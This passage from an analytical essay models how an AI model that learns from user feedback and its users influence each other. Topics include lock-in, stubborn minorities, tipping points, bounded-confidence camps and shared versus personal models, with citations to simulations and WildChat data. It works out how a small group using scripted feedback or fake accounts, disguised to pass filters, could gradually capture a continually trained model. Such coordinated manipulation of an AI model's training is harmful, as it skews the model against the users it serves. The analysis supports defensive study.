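The theorem concerns what agents believe after listening to others, although it is printed with the symbol for the private estimate. That symbol must be a mistake, because an average of independent measurements converges to the truth however much people trust the AI, and the proof in the appendix defines the error in terms of the aggregate belief. The proof shows only that the error in the locked-in belief never shrinks to zero, not how large it is. With many users, the noise in their early measurements would partly cancel.

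A popular assistant won't necessarily cause lock-in, even though N − 1 in the threshold could be in the hundreds of millions. As Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote, people give each member of a group less trust as the group grows. A poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. Each new user also dilutes the others' influence on the assistant, because the training weights in the averaging rule sum to 1. If λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out and lock-in requires λ₂ > 1, meaning that people trust the assistant's judgment more than their own.

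This objection removes the claim about size but not the mechanism. If the AI's total trust in its users is 5 instead of 1, people only need to trust it at more than 0.2. An extension in the appendix covers unequal trust that changes slowly over time. There, the product of each user's trust in the AI and the AI's trust in that user, summed over all users, has to stay above 1. Ten devoted users could be enough, since the sum is 2.5 if trust is 0.5 both ways for each of them. It's hard to say what λ₁ would be for a real assistant, since training on feedback doesn't involve adding up stated precisions.

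### If there is no true answer

Both papers assume there is a fact to discover, but a question of value may not have one. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each person gets one unbiased signal about the fact, while in Qiu and colleagues' model, people can measure it repeatedly.

The conserved quantity doesn't require a true answer, because its derivation involves only positions and rates, and the two-island formula doesn't require one either. If the majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, the consensus equals the majority's influence, and the learning gap is the difference between that influence and the majority's share of the population. For a question of value, the speed theorem then concerns fairness, because an assistant that updates quickly won't necessarily bring each group's influence closer to its share of the population.

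The result on local AIs needs more reinterpretation, because no group is better informed than another about a pure question of value. But some questions concern one group more than others. If nurses should have the main say in how an assistant talks to nurses, and lawyers in how it talks to lawyers, a single set of training weights can't achieve both.

When the lock-in model is applied to a question with no correct answer, the shared belief can't be false, but it still depends on early events. Above the threshold, the reactions of the first few rounds fix the group's position, and later ones barely change it. If people came to think differently after reflection or new experience, the shared belief would stay largely the same, which could still be harmful.

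### Evidence from a simulation and from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on opinions by simulating 100 agents, each played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. Another copy played an authority that could see every agent's statement. The agents' beliefs came from Reddit discussions of four contested claims, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Each round, the agents consulted the authority and restated their beliefs, and a stronger model placed each statement on a scale from 0 to 1.

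On all four topics, the range of opinions narrowed and the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether people will remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier. The agents began in two camps with a mean near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they had gathered around 0.9. The move to an extreme recurred across eight runs.

A two-way loop predicts the narrowing but not the move to an extreme. Equal averaging would have left that group close to 0.5. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Agents had to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and were told not to call the issue complex, which discouraged middle positions. The consultation prompt also required choosing one of the existing beliefs, so the process was closer to copying than to averaging. GPT-4.1-Nano's own leanings may also have contributed. The agents received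 no outside evidence. Their weights also stayed fixed, so the set-up resembles an assistant with shared memory more than one that updates its weights.

The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT on a mirror site over about a year. After removing 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract over five million concepts and pick out the 2.5% most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, from general to specific. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts in each randomly chosen pair. It runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated.

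Qiu and colleagues first tested whether the diversity of users' messages fell over time. For value-laden concepts, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. A shift of specialised work between the two models might explain some differences, but the researchers doubt that it explains this one.

They then looked for a sudden downward bend in the trend when the site switched to a newer version, on the assumption that most other influences change smoothly. On the main measure, they found one at all three switches with usable data. Results for the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch depended on the measure, and on one measure the trend bent upwards, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06).

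A further test followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, date, language and other factors. Diversity was lower after version switches on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

These results are weak evidence for a loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having trained on more recent user data, and any of those differences could change what people ask about. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, not their positions on them, which is a more serious problem for questions of value. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate would look alike, and a population could come to agree on many subjects without any fall in the measured diversity.

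Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies with their own chatbots could get better evidence from randomised experiments. For example, a developer could keep some users on an older version while others get the updates, and ask both groups the same questions about their values before and after.

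## Can a small group that never changes its mind capture the model?

When users also learn from the model, those whose opinions are harder to change have more influence on everyone's final opinions. A group that never changes its mind, however small, can bring the model and all the other users to its own position if the others follow the model at least slightly and have no other source of opinions. This can take anywhere from months to centuries, and if the other users are even a little independent, the model won't move all the way to the group's position.

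### Full and partial stubbornness

A stubborn agent, or zealot, influences others and never changes its own opinion. Among an assistant's users, this could be an activist with settled views, a company that scripts its feedback or someone with a network of fake accounts. Users count as stubborn if their feedback never changes, whatever they believe, so an account that gives a thumbs-down to every cautious answer qualifies.

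The stubborn share s is the part of the training signal that comes from stubborn users on one side. It can be much larger than those users' share of the population. If training weights followed Cursor's token shares, 0.15% of users could supply 1% of the signal just by being as active as the average member of the heaviest tenth of users.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which dates from the 1990s, covers everything between full stubbornness and full openness. It is the DeGroot model with each agent also pulled back towards its own starting opinion. Close to the notation of *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), the update is

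u(t+1) = (I − Θ) W u(t) + Θ u(0)

where u(t) is the list of opinions, W is a matrix of weights like DeGroot's, and Θ is a diagonal matrix that holds each agent's stubbornness θ_i. An agent with θ_i = 0 averages as DeGroot described, and an agent with θ_i = 1 never moves. Someone with θ_i = 0.2 gives a weight of 0.8 to the average of what they hear and 0.2 to where they started, in every round.

The opinions settle where another round would leave them unchanged. Setting u(t+1) and u(t) equal and solving gives the final opinions as V u(0), with

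V = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹ Θ.

Each row of V sums to 1, so everyone ends at a weighted average of the starting opinions. The Θ on the right multiplies each person's column by their stubbornness, so a fully open person's column is all zeros and their starting opinion doesn't affect where anyone ends up. *Gossips and Prejudices* (2013) proves that the opinions converge if everyone is influenced, directly or through others, by at least one person with some stubbornness. The fixed opinion is traditionally the starting one, but *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) allows it to come from elsewhere, such as the media.

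### A stubborn group on one side

Suppose the stubborn users are at 1, while the model and everyone else start at 0.30. If the other users never move, a stubborn group with a 1% share raises the users' weighted mean to 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307, and the model converges to that. The effect is proportional to the group's share, so even a 10% share moves the model only to 0.37.

The outcome changes completely if the other users follow the model at rate β. Write X for the model's distance from 1 and Y for the other users' average distance from 1. The stubborn users' distance is zero, so the two rules become

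X(t+1) = (1 − η) X(t) + η(1 − s) Y(t)

Y(t+1) = (1 − β) Y(t) + β X(t)

Without stubborn users, βX + ηY would stay constant, just as βx + ηū did in the two-way loop. Stubborn users make it fall by ηβsY each round until the other users reach 1. The model therefore ends at 1 for any s above zero.

The same quantity gives the speed. Within a few dozen updates the model and the other users are almost at the same position, so βX + ηY is about (η + β)Y, and each round removes a fraction ηβs/(η + β) of it. The distance to 1 then halves in about

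0.69 × (1/η + 1/β) / s

updates. With η = 0.10 and β = 0.02, that is about 4,150 updates for a stubborn share of 1%, or 2.4 years at five hours per update. For a share of 10% it is about 410 updates, or 85 days.

When 1% of users never change their minds, the model moves from 0.30 to 0.48 in the first year. The other users' average moves too and always stays within 0.006 of the model, so comparing the model with its current users would not reveal the drift.

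Making the model update more slowly gives little protection, because the drift is already limited mainly by how slowly users change their minds. Halving the model's update rate η lengthens the half-life by 17%, while halving the users' rate β lengthens it by 83%. The result is also very sensitive to the assumed β. At 0.02 per five-hour update, a user would move halfway to a fixed model in a week, which is surely too fast for most questions of value. If users instead take a month to move 2% of the way, the half-life for a stubborn share of 1% is about 290 years, and the model would stay close to 0.307 over the lifetime of any real product.

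Most users also have friends, work and news to keep their opinions in place. In Friedkin–Johnsen terms, suppose each of the other users has θ = 0.001, the same weak pull towards their own preference as in the earlier example of two-way learning. The formula from that example still applies if the stubborn users count as people who don't conform at all. The model settles at

x* = (s + (1 − s)(1 − f) b) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − f))

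where b is the other users' preferred position, here 0.30, and f is how far they conform to the model. With β = 0.02, 1 − f is 1/21.

| Stubborn share s | Others never move | Others follow the model, with θ = 0.001 | Others only follow the model | Half-life in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.301 | 0.314 | 1 | 24 years |
| 1% | 0.307 | 0.423 | 1 | 2.4 years |
| 10% | 0.370 | 0.790 | 1 | 85 days |

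If an anchor pulls on the other users one-twentieth as strongly as the model does, the model settles at 0.42 when stubborn users supply 1% of the signal. Those stubborn users still have 17.5% of the influence on the outcome, and they would have half if they supplied about 4.5% of the signal. A strong enough anchor in the model's own update would also limit capture.

### Two stubborn groups that disagree

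Real populations usually have stubborn people on more than one side. Let a share s₁ of the signal come from stubborn users at 1 and a share s₀ from stubborn users at 0, while everyone else only follows the model. The model stops moving when the two pulls balance, which means s₁(1 − x) = s₀x, and so

x* = s₁ / (s₁ + s₀).

If stubborn users at 1 supply 2% of the signal and stubborn users at 0 supply 1%, the model ends at 0.67, wherever the users behind the other 97% started. Even a much smaller opposing group prevents complete capture. When stubborn users at 1 supply 1% of the signal and those at 0 supply 0.1%, the model ends at 0.91 instead of 1.

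If stubborn users hold many different positions, the model settles at the weighted mean of those positions. That would do little harm if these users were a fair sample of all users. They can capture the model only if they lean one way, as they might if an organised campaign faced only scattered opponents.

Physicists found the same formula in the voter model, where each person holds one of two opinions and repeatedly copies a randomly chosen neighbour. On average, copying people at random has the same effect as averaging their opinions. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, added zealots, who never change their minds, for both opinions to a population where anyone can meet anyone. The share of people with a given opinion settles, on average, at that opinion's share of the zealots. In simulations of 1,000 voters with 120 zealots on one side and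 60 on the other, opinions centred on a two-to-one split.

The split keeps varying around this average, and how much it varies depends on the number of zealots but hardly at all on the size of the population. With ten zealots on each side, Mobilia and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.11 for the share of people with either opinion, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. A few zealots on each side can therefore prevent any lasting majority.

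Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, proved that opinions never settle when people meet at random and move part of the way towards whoever they meet, if the population includes stubborn agents who never change their minds and disagree with each other. Their simplest example has one ordinary person and two stubborn ones, whose opinions are fixed at 0 and 1. The same example could describe a model that updates on one reaction at a time, moving a fraction η of the way towards 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model's position averages 1/2 over time, with a long-run variance of η/(4(2 − η)). For η = 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.11. Eventually, a long enough run of reactions from one side will occur to move the model close to that end.

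Pooling reactions makes these swings much smaller. If each update averages 1,000 randomly drawn reactions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.004. These swings would hardly affect an assistant with millions of users, but they might affect one that serves a single team or one whose shared memory can change because of a single note.

Two equally strong groups don't always cancel each other out. In *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, Zheng and Porter (2026) place two media sources at equal distances from the centre, and each person is more likely to hear the one closer to their opinion. A large cluster of people can drift towards one source, because if its members lean slightly to one side, they hear more from that side.

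### Which stubborn users have the most influence

A stubborn agent's position in the network can matter as much as its persistence. *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (Mobilia, 2003) places one zealot in an infinite grid of voters who copy their neighbours. Neighbours can change the zealot's opinion, but it keeps returning to the one it favours. On a line or a flat grid, everyone eventually shares the zealot's opinion, although on the flat grid the remaining disagreement shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/ln t. In three dimensions, the zealot wins over only part of the population, and its influence fades with distance.

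Tracing opinions backwards explains the difference. Each person copied their opinion from a neighbour, who copied it from another, and so on, so the path back is a random walk across the grid. In one or two dimensions, a random walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three dimensions it may never get there.

Every user is one step from the model, so distance does not protect it from stubborn users. Suppose we trace one of the model's opinions back to the user who supplied it. With probability s, that user is stubborn and the trace ends. Otherwise, the user got the opinion from the model earlier, and we trace it back another round. Reaching a stubborn user takes 1/s rounds on average, and each round goes back about 1/η + 1/β updates. The product, (1/s)(1/η + 1/β), is the time in the half-life formula.

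Yildiz and colleagues (2013) asked which positions in a network give stubborn agents the most influence on everyone else's opinions, and *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) studies the same question. In a social network, the best positions depend on who listens to whom. If users talk only to the assistant, a stubborn user's influence depends only on their training weight, so a campaign gains the most influence by producing as much feedback as it can.

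A campaign could also persuade the assistant's users elsewhere. If an outside source moves every user a fraction ε of the way towards 1 in each round, the model drifts about as fast as it would with a stubborn share of ε/β. With β = 0.02, an outside pull of 0.0002 per round has about the same effect as stubborn users who supply 1% of the training signal. Limiting how much any one user counts in training would not help. It's also less clear that the model should resist this drift, since the users would really have changed their minds.

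### Why some models have a tipping point

In the averaging models, a stubborn group's influence grows smoothly with its size. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) found a sharp threshold instead. In its model, a person can hold opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices one of their opinions to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both keep only that opinion. If not, the listener adds it. A committed fraction p of the population always holds A, and everyone else starts with B.

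If anyone can talk to anyone, the threshold is p = 9.8%. Below it, most people keep B, and A can take over a finite population only through a rare run of chance events. The expected wait for this grows exponentially with population size, so it practically never happens in a large population. Above the threshold, A takes over in a time that grows only with the logarithm of population size. The share of people who hold only B drops abruptly at the threshold, from about 65% to zero.

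When users only follow the AI model, nothing returns them to their earlier views, so small pushes from a stubborn 1% add up. In Xie and colleagues' model, by contrast, the majority undoes most of the committed group's work before the group can finish it. Someone who holds B and hears A now holds both, but the next speaker they meet will most likely voice B and make them drop A again.

A restoring force isn't enough to produce a threshold, though. Users with a weak pull towards their own preference also resist, but their resistance grows in proportion to how far they have moved. It always balances the stubborn group's pull at some point, and that point shifts gradually as s rises. In the model with a threshold, resistance comes from the number of people who still hold B, so each person who abandons B weakens it, and beyond a certain point it collapses. The same seems to hold for the voter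 model, since the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports a phase transition when people's response to their neighbours is nonlinear.

The 10% figure is also specific to this model. The primer *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives thresholds between 10% and 40% when people differ in how committed they are. On sparse random networks, the threshold is lower when people have fewer contacts, according to *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013).

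### Experiments on committed minorities

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment with people. Participants met in pairs and tried to coordinate on a name. Once a convention had formed, a committed minority kept using a different name. When the minority made up about 25% of the group, it overturned the convention. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites estimates from outside the laboratory that range from as little as 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

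Ashery and colleagues ran the naming game with language models. Most populations had 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each round, two agents each chose one of two letters, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed an agent its last few rounds but did not mention a wider population. To test how stable a convention was, they filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, then introduced agents that always played the other.

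The critical share ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67%, a majority, for Llama-2-70b-Chat. Much of the variation came from the letters themselves. Each population had a stronger letter, which it was more likely to settle on when starting from scratch, and overturning a convention on that letter took a larger group. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Single agents had shown no preference between the letters in the first round, so testing agents one at a time would have missed this effect.

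For most models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if this happened within 30 rounds of play per agent. A small group that could have succeeded with more time would therefore be counted as too small. In the runs they describe, however, populations with a group below the threshold settled into a mixed state, which fits a real threshold better than slow drift.

Later work gives similar results in populations much larger than 24. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), which studies populations of 100 to 10,000 agents, the critical share approaches the value that theory predicts for very large populations. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, also simulated 10,000 agents. Each agent drew its choices from a table instead of querying a language model at every step. The table gave the choice probabilities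 of one of four models for every possible memory of the agent's last five interactions. The agents coordinated on one of two words, such as "young" and "old". The researchers ran 200 simulations for each fraction of committed agents and defined the critical share as the smallest fraction that overturned the convention at least half the time. When any agent could meet any other, the median critical shares across word pairs were as follows.

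| Source of the agents' choices | To overturn the stronger word | To overturn the weaker word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |

The critical share depended heavily on the committed agents' positions in the network. When a few agents had many contacts and most had few, the median critical share was 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they held the least connected positions. A user's weight in an assistant's training plays much the same role as an agent's connections, so a committed group of heavy users could probably tip a convention when the same number of light users would fail.

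In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, a 2026 study, six committed agents among 24, matching the human figure of 25%, overturned a convention in 162 interactions. This was a single run chosen as an illustration, so it provides little evidence of where the threshold lies.

None of these experiments updates a model's weights, and all of them reward agents for matching one another. An agent that leaves the majority loses points until enough others have left too, which protects an established convention against a small group. Questions of value often lack this protection, because a user who wants blunter answers loses nothing if other users prefer gentler ones. Influence proportional to a group's size is therefore probably a better first guess than a tipping point. Tipping points seem more likely where people or copies of an assistant have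 to coordinate, for example on the terms they use in shared notes.

For most questions of value, then, a developer shouldn't treat 10% or 25% as a safety margin. A stubborn group far below either figure still moves an averaging model, and small amounts of bad data may affect training more strongly than averaging predicts.

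## When do the model and its users split into camps?

In the averaging models so far, agents take every opinion into account, however far it is from the rest. Bounded confidence models instead assume that agents ignore opinions more than a distance d, the confidence radius, from their own. A group can then split into camps that never reunite, and an assistant that learns from the group can end up in one of them.

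### How camps form

The best-known bounded confidence model comes from Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002). In each round, each person adopts the average of all opinions, including their own, that lie within a distance d of theirs. This is DeGroot's averaging with weights that change as people move into or out of range of one another.

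Suppose six people start with opinions evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and d = 0.20, so at first each person hears only their nearest neighbours.

| Round | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.767 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.712 | 0.774 |
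| 5 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 |

The people at the two ends have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards and opinions bunch together behind them. After round 4, the third person moves down because two people are in range below and only one above, while the fourth moves up. The gap between them grows to 0.24, which is more than the radius, even though nobody has become less open-minded and everyone had a neighbour in range throughout.

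The split is permanent because people on each side of the gap now average only opinions from their own side, so no one's opinion can move into the gap. Hegselmann and Krause note that groups of up to four people always reach consensus if they start out connected by an unbroken chain of people, each within range of the next, but with five or more the chain can break later.

*Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000) instead has people meet in random pairs. If two people's opinions are within d of each other, each moves a fixed fraction (at most half) of the way towards the other. Otherwise neither moves. Areas where opinions are slightly denser attract more opinions, until only a few narrow clusters remain. Each cluster absorbs the people within about d on either side, so clusters end up roughly 2d apart. The number of clusters is therefore about 1/(2d),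 rounded down, which gives five at d = 0.10, two at 0.20 and one at 0.30.

Hegselmann and Krause's simulations follow the same broad pattern: one random set of 625 opinions ended with 38 different opinions at a radius of 0.01, two camps at 0.15 and consensus at 0.25. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) puts the threshold for consensus in the Hegselmann-Krause version at about 0.19. In the pairwise version, one dominant cluster forms when the radius is above about 0.27, although small groups can survive near the extremes until it reaches 0.50. These figures assume that opinions start evenly spread over the scale.

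If everyone has the same radius, opinions in Hegselmann and Krause's version provably stop moving after a finite number of rounds. In the pairwise version they provably converge, but usually approach their limits without reaching them. Opinions also settle in simulations with unequal radii, though Lorenz reports that convergence had not been proved for that case.

A larger radius doesn't always bring more agreement. Lorenz describes a range of radii, smaller than those that produce two camps, where opinions still reach consensus, but only after a very long time. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) admits that the 2002 article wrongly suggested smooth transitions. Hegselmann also notes that a consensus can break down when the radius grows. Even a tiny rounding error can change who is in range, so Hegselmann's new method uses exact fractions.

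### One assistant among fixed users

In a simple example, five users are fixed at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and an assistant's model starts at 0.45. At each update, the model moves to the average of its own position and those of all users within a distance d. With d = 0.20, only the user at 0.3 is in range at first, so the model moves to 0.375. The user at 0.2 is now in range too, and the model moves to 0.29. That brings in the user at 0.1, and the model moves to 0.22 and then settles at 0.20, in the middle of the camp of three. With d = 0.50, all five users are in range and the model settles at their mean, 0.46.

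The table shows where the model settles from this and two other starting positions.

| Radius | Start at 0.45 | Start at 0.55 | Start at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

When the model averaged all its users, its starting position eventually stopped mattering, but with a small radius that position decides which camp the model joins. A model that starts at 0.55 joins neither camp, because at a radius of 0.20 no user is in range, and at 0.30 it learns from one user on each side and their pulls cancel. Lorenz reports a similar result for groups whose members have different radii, where open-minded people can form a cluster between two closed-minded camps. Lorenz calls this "sitting between the chairs".

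The outcome changes abruptly with the radius. Starting from 0.45, the model ends at 0.20 if the radius is 0.44 and at 0.46 if the radius is 0.45.

One model can keep learning from two camps only if both are within the radius d in which it learns from users. Suppose the camps are a distance D apart and the larger one supplies a share q of the training signal. The weighted mean of the two is then qD from the smaller camp, so the model can stay there only if d is at least qD. For camps 0.60 apart, d must be at least 0.30 if they are equally large, but at least 0.54 if the larger one supplies 90% of the signal. Small minorities are therefore the easiest to lose. A 10% minority would have 10% of the influence under plain averaging, but here it has no influence once it is farther than d from the model.

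When the model joins a camp, the result isn't clearly worse for users as a whole. In the example, the model's average distance from the five users is 0.30 when it settles at 0.20 and 0.31 when it settles at 0.46. But its average distance from the two users at the upper end is 0.65 in the first case and 0.39 in the second.

### What could play the part of the radius?

Filters on feedback, the limits of reinforcement learning and users' freedom to leave might each act like a confidence radius. These are interpretations, because the bounded confidence research described here is about people and does not test any of the three in an assistant.

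A developer might discard unusual feedback to keep out spam and sabotage. If "unusual" means far from the model's current position, the filter works exactly like a radius. The outcome depends on whether the filter moves with the model. In the example with d = 0.20, a moving filter lets the model move to 0.20, because each step brings new users into range. A filter fixed around the original position of 0.45 would admit only the user at 0.3, and the model would stop there.

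Composer's deliberately broken tool calls are indirect evidence that a filter can affect what a model learns, although Cursor filtered examples by format, not by anyone's opinion.

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model gives. If the model gives an answer once in a million conversations, there is only a 0.1% chance that 1,000 conversations will include it, so users who want that answer can hardly make it more common. Ten million conversations will almost certainly include it, but the push towards it would still be weak. In a simple case with two possible answers and a fixed difference in reward, the expected push towards the rarer answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability. At p = 0.0001, the push is about 2,500 times weaker than at p = 0.5.

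This limit is more like an influence that fades with distance than a sharp cut-off. Composer's broken calls fit the idea, since training presumably reinforced errors the model already made occasionally. A developer can also get around the limit by training on answers that users or staff wrote.

Users who dislike an assistant's answers can stop using it, which also ends their feedback. If users leave for good once the model is more than d away, only the user at 0.3 stays in the example with d = 0.20, and the model settles there. If users instead come back whenever the model is within d of them, it follows the original path to 0.20 and ends with three users. Either way, the developer would see a misleading improvement, because the average distance between the model and its current users falls from 0.31 with all five present to zero in the first case and 0.07 in the second. A measure like Cursor's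 count of dissatisfied follow-up messages could also improve, because people who have left send no messages. If the users at 0.8 and 0.9 move to a rival assistant that starts at 0.70, the rival will settle at 0.85, and each product will serve only people near its own position.

A developer could check whether people leave over disagreements about values by asking new users about their values and later comparing those who left with those who stayed. Many people probably choose an assistant for its price or how well it helps with their work, and put up with answers they disagree with.

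### Extremists and other fixed signals

A confidence radius offers some protection against a stubborn group. If the group is at 1 and the model is at 0.30, a radius of 0.20 prevents the group from influencing the model directly. The group can still influence it indirectly, through people with opinions in between. A campaign could also disguise its position by always giving feedback just inside the model's radius, moving the model a little at a time.

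*How can extremism prevail?* (Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues, 2002) studies how a few confident extremists can win over moderates. Each agent has an opinion x between −1 and 1 and an uncertainty u, so it finds opinions from x − u to x + u acceptable. If agent i's range overlaps agent j's by a length h, then i moves j's opinion in proportion to h/u_i − 1, or not at all if that number is negative. An extremist whose narrow range lies inside a moderate's wide one has full influence on the moderate. The moderate has no influence in return if its uncertainty is more than twice the extremist's. Uncertainties also spread between agents, so moderates who meet extremists become more certain.

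The table gives four runs with 200 agents, an uncertainty of 0.1 for extremists and equal numbers of extremists at both ends.

| Moderates' initial uncertainty | Extremists' share | What the moderates did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 96% did not join an extreme |
| 1.2 | 25% | 43% joined one extreme and 56% the other |
| 1.4 | 10% | 98% joined the same extreme |
| 1.4 (different random start) | 10% | all but one stayed near the centre |

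In the two runs with the highest uncertainty, most moderates first gathered near the centre and became more certain. In one run, the cluster formed slightly off centre and lost contact with the extremists on the far side, and the extremists on the near side then drew it towards them. In the other run, the cluster lost contact with both sides and stayed where it was. A group that had reached a moderate consensus halfway through a run could therefore still be drawn to an extreme.

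The result depends on the details of the model. When Deffuant and colleagues kept every agent's uncertainty fixed, the population converged on one extreme only when the moderates' uncertainty was around 1. Above 1.2, the moderates always stayed near the centre.

A stronger signal can also attract fewer followers. Suppose the signal is a group of radicals fixed at 0.9, one moderate starts at 0.5, another starts at 0.7, and the radius is 0.20. With one to four radicals, both moderates end up at 0.9, because the upper one moves slowly enough to stay in range of the lower one, which follows it. With five radicals, the upper moderate moves to 0.81 in the first round while the lower one moves to 0.60. They are then out of range of each other, and the lower moderate stays where it is permanently.

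In *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, Hegselmann (2014) reports the same effect for 50 moderates and 1 to 50 radicals. At some radii, the number of followers fell as the number of radicals rose. At others, a few radicals won no followers, a slightly larger group suddenly won all the moderates, and still larger groups won fewer. The group of radicals can also represent one charismatic leader whose opinion counts many times or, in an assistant's case, one user with a large training weight. Hegselmann ran each setting only once, starting from evenly spaced opinions, and warns that random starting opinions might give different results.

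The same thing could happen between an assistant and its users. Suppose again that the ordinary users and the model start at 0.30 and a stubborn group is at 1, with η = 0.10 and β = 0.02, but ordinary users now leave if the model gets more than 0.20 away from them. If the group supplies 10% of the training signal, the model never gets more than about 0.06 ahead of the ordinary users, so they stay and slowly follow it to 1. If the group supplies half of the signal, the model moves too fast for the ordinary users, who leave after about ten updates, when they have only reached 0.32. The model then continues to 1 without them.

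A preference for nearby opinions can have similar effects without any cut-off, as in the drift model of Zheng and Porter with its two opposed media sources. If the sources are at M and −M on a scale from −1 to 1, the average pull on a cluster at position x is proportional to

M tanh(5x/2) − x,

where the 5 sets how strongly people favour the nearer source. Close to the centre, this is approximately (5M/2 − 1)x. If M is below 0.4, the bracket is negative and the cluster returns to the centre after a small disturbance. If M is above 0.4, any small lean grows, and the cluster drifts towards one source until it stops somewhat short of it.

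An assistant with two equally strong groups of stubborn users could drift toward one of them if people gave it more feedback when it was closer to their own position. Under plain averaging, it would stay halfway between the groups. In simulations from *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* (Glass and Glass, 2020), a small change in the settings could move all the ordinary agents from one stubborn group to the other. In many cases, the most successful group was neither very large nor very extreme.

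### One shared model or many personal ones

Developers could give each user, or each group of users, a separate model instead of fitting one model to everyone. To see the effect, we can apply the two-way averaging equations to the same five users, with equal training weights, no confidence radius, η = 0.10 and β = 0.02. Every model starts at 0.45. The table shows where three of the users end up.

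| User's starting position | With one shared model | With a personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

The shared model removes all the differences between users. With personal models, users remain five-sixths as far apart as they were, and they come closer only because their models all started at the same place. Averaging with personal models therefore keeps most of the division but doesn't add to it. To push users further apart, an assistant would have to do more than average, such as give each user a stronger version of their own view.

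Personal models also prevent stubborn users from capturing a model that everyone shares, since each can capture only their own. Models for groups are a riskier compromise. Suppose stubborn users supply 1% of all feedback, but they all belong to a group that supplies a tenth of it. They then supply 10% of the feedback to that group's model. On the earlier figures, its distance from their position would halve in about 85 days, compared with 2.4 years for a shared model. Everyone outside the group is safe from them, but the rest of the group is much more exposed. The versions of Composer that Cursor is exploring for particular organisations would involve this trade-off if they kept learning.

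In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, all the agents consulted one authority and their opinions narrowed, which somewhat supports the idea that a shared model brings opinions together.

Evidence on when users split into camps comes from simulated social feeds. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) used language models to play users who wrote posts and updated their stance after reading each other's posts. In the baseline, only a user's existing contacts saw each post. The recommendation algorithms either added new contacts before the simulation started or showed individual posts to extra users. They matched users who had many contacts in common or who were both close in the network and similar in opinion.

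Average polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, and average distance from a neutral opinion were generally higher with recommendations than without, by up to 0.12 in the main experiments. Recommendations gave each simulated user a larger audience. In an averaging model, that would normally bring opinions together, so these agents were probably doing something other than averaging. They also had no memory of earlier posts, so the simulation can't show how people's views harden over months with a personal assistant.

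Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that seeing opposing political views can make people more polarised in some settings. In bounded confidence models, distant opinions have no effect. If they sometimes push people's views further away, a shared model with views between those of two camps could widen the gap between them, and separate models might do less harm than the averaging equations suggest.

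## Does training on feedback behave like averaging?

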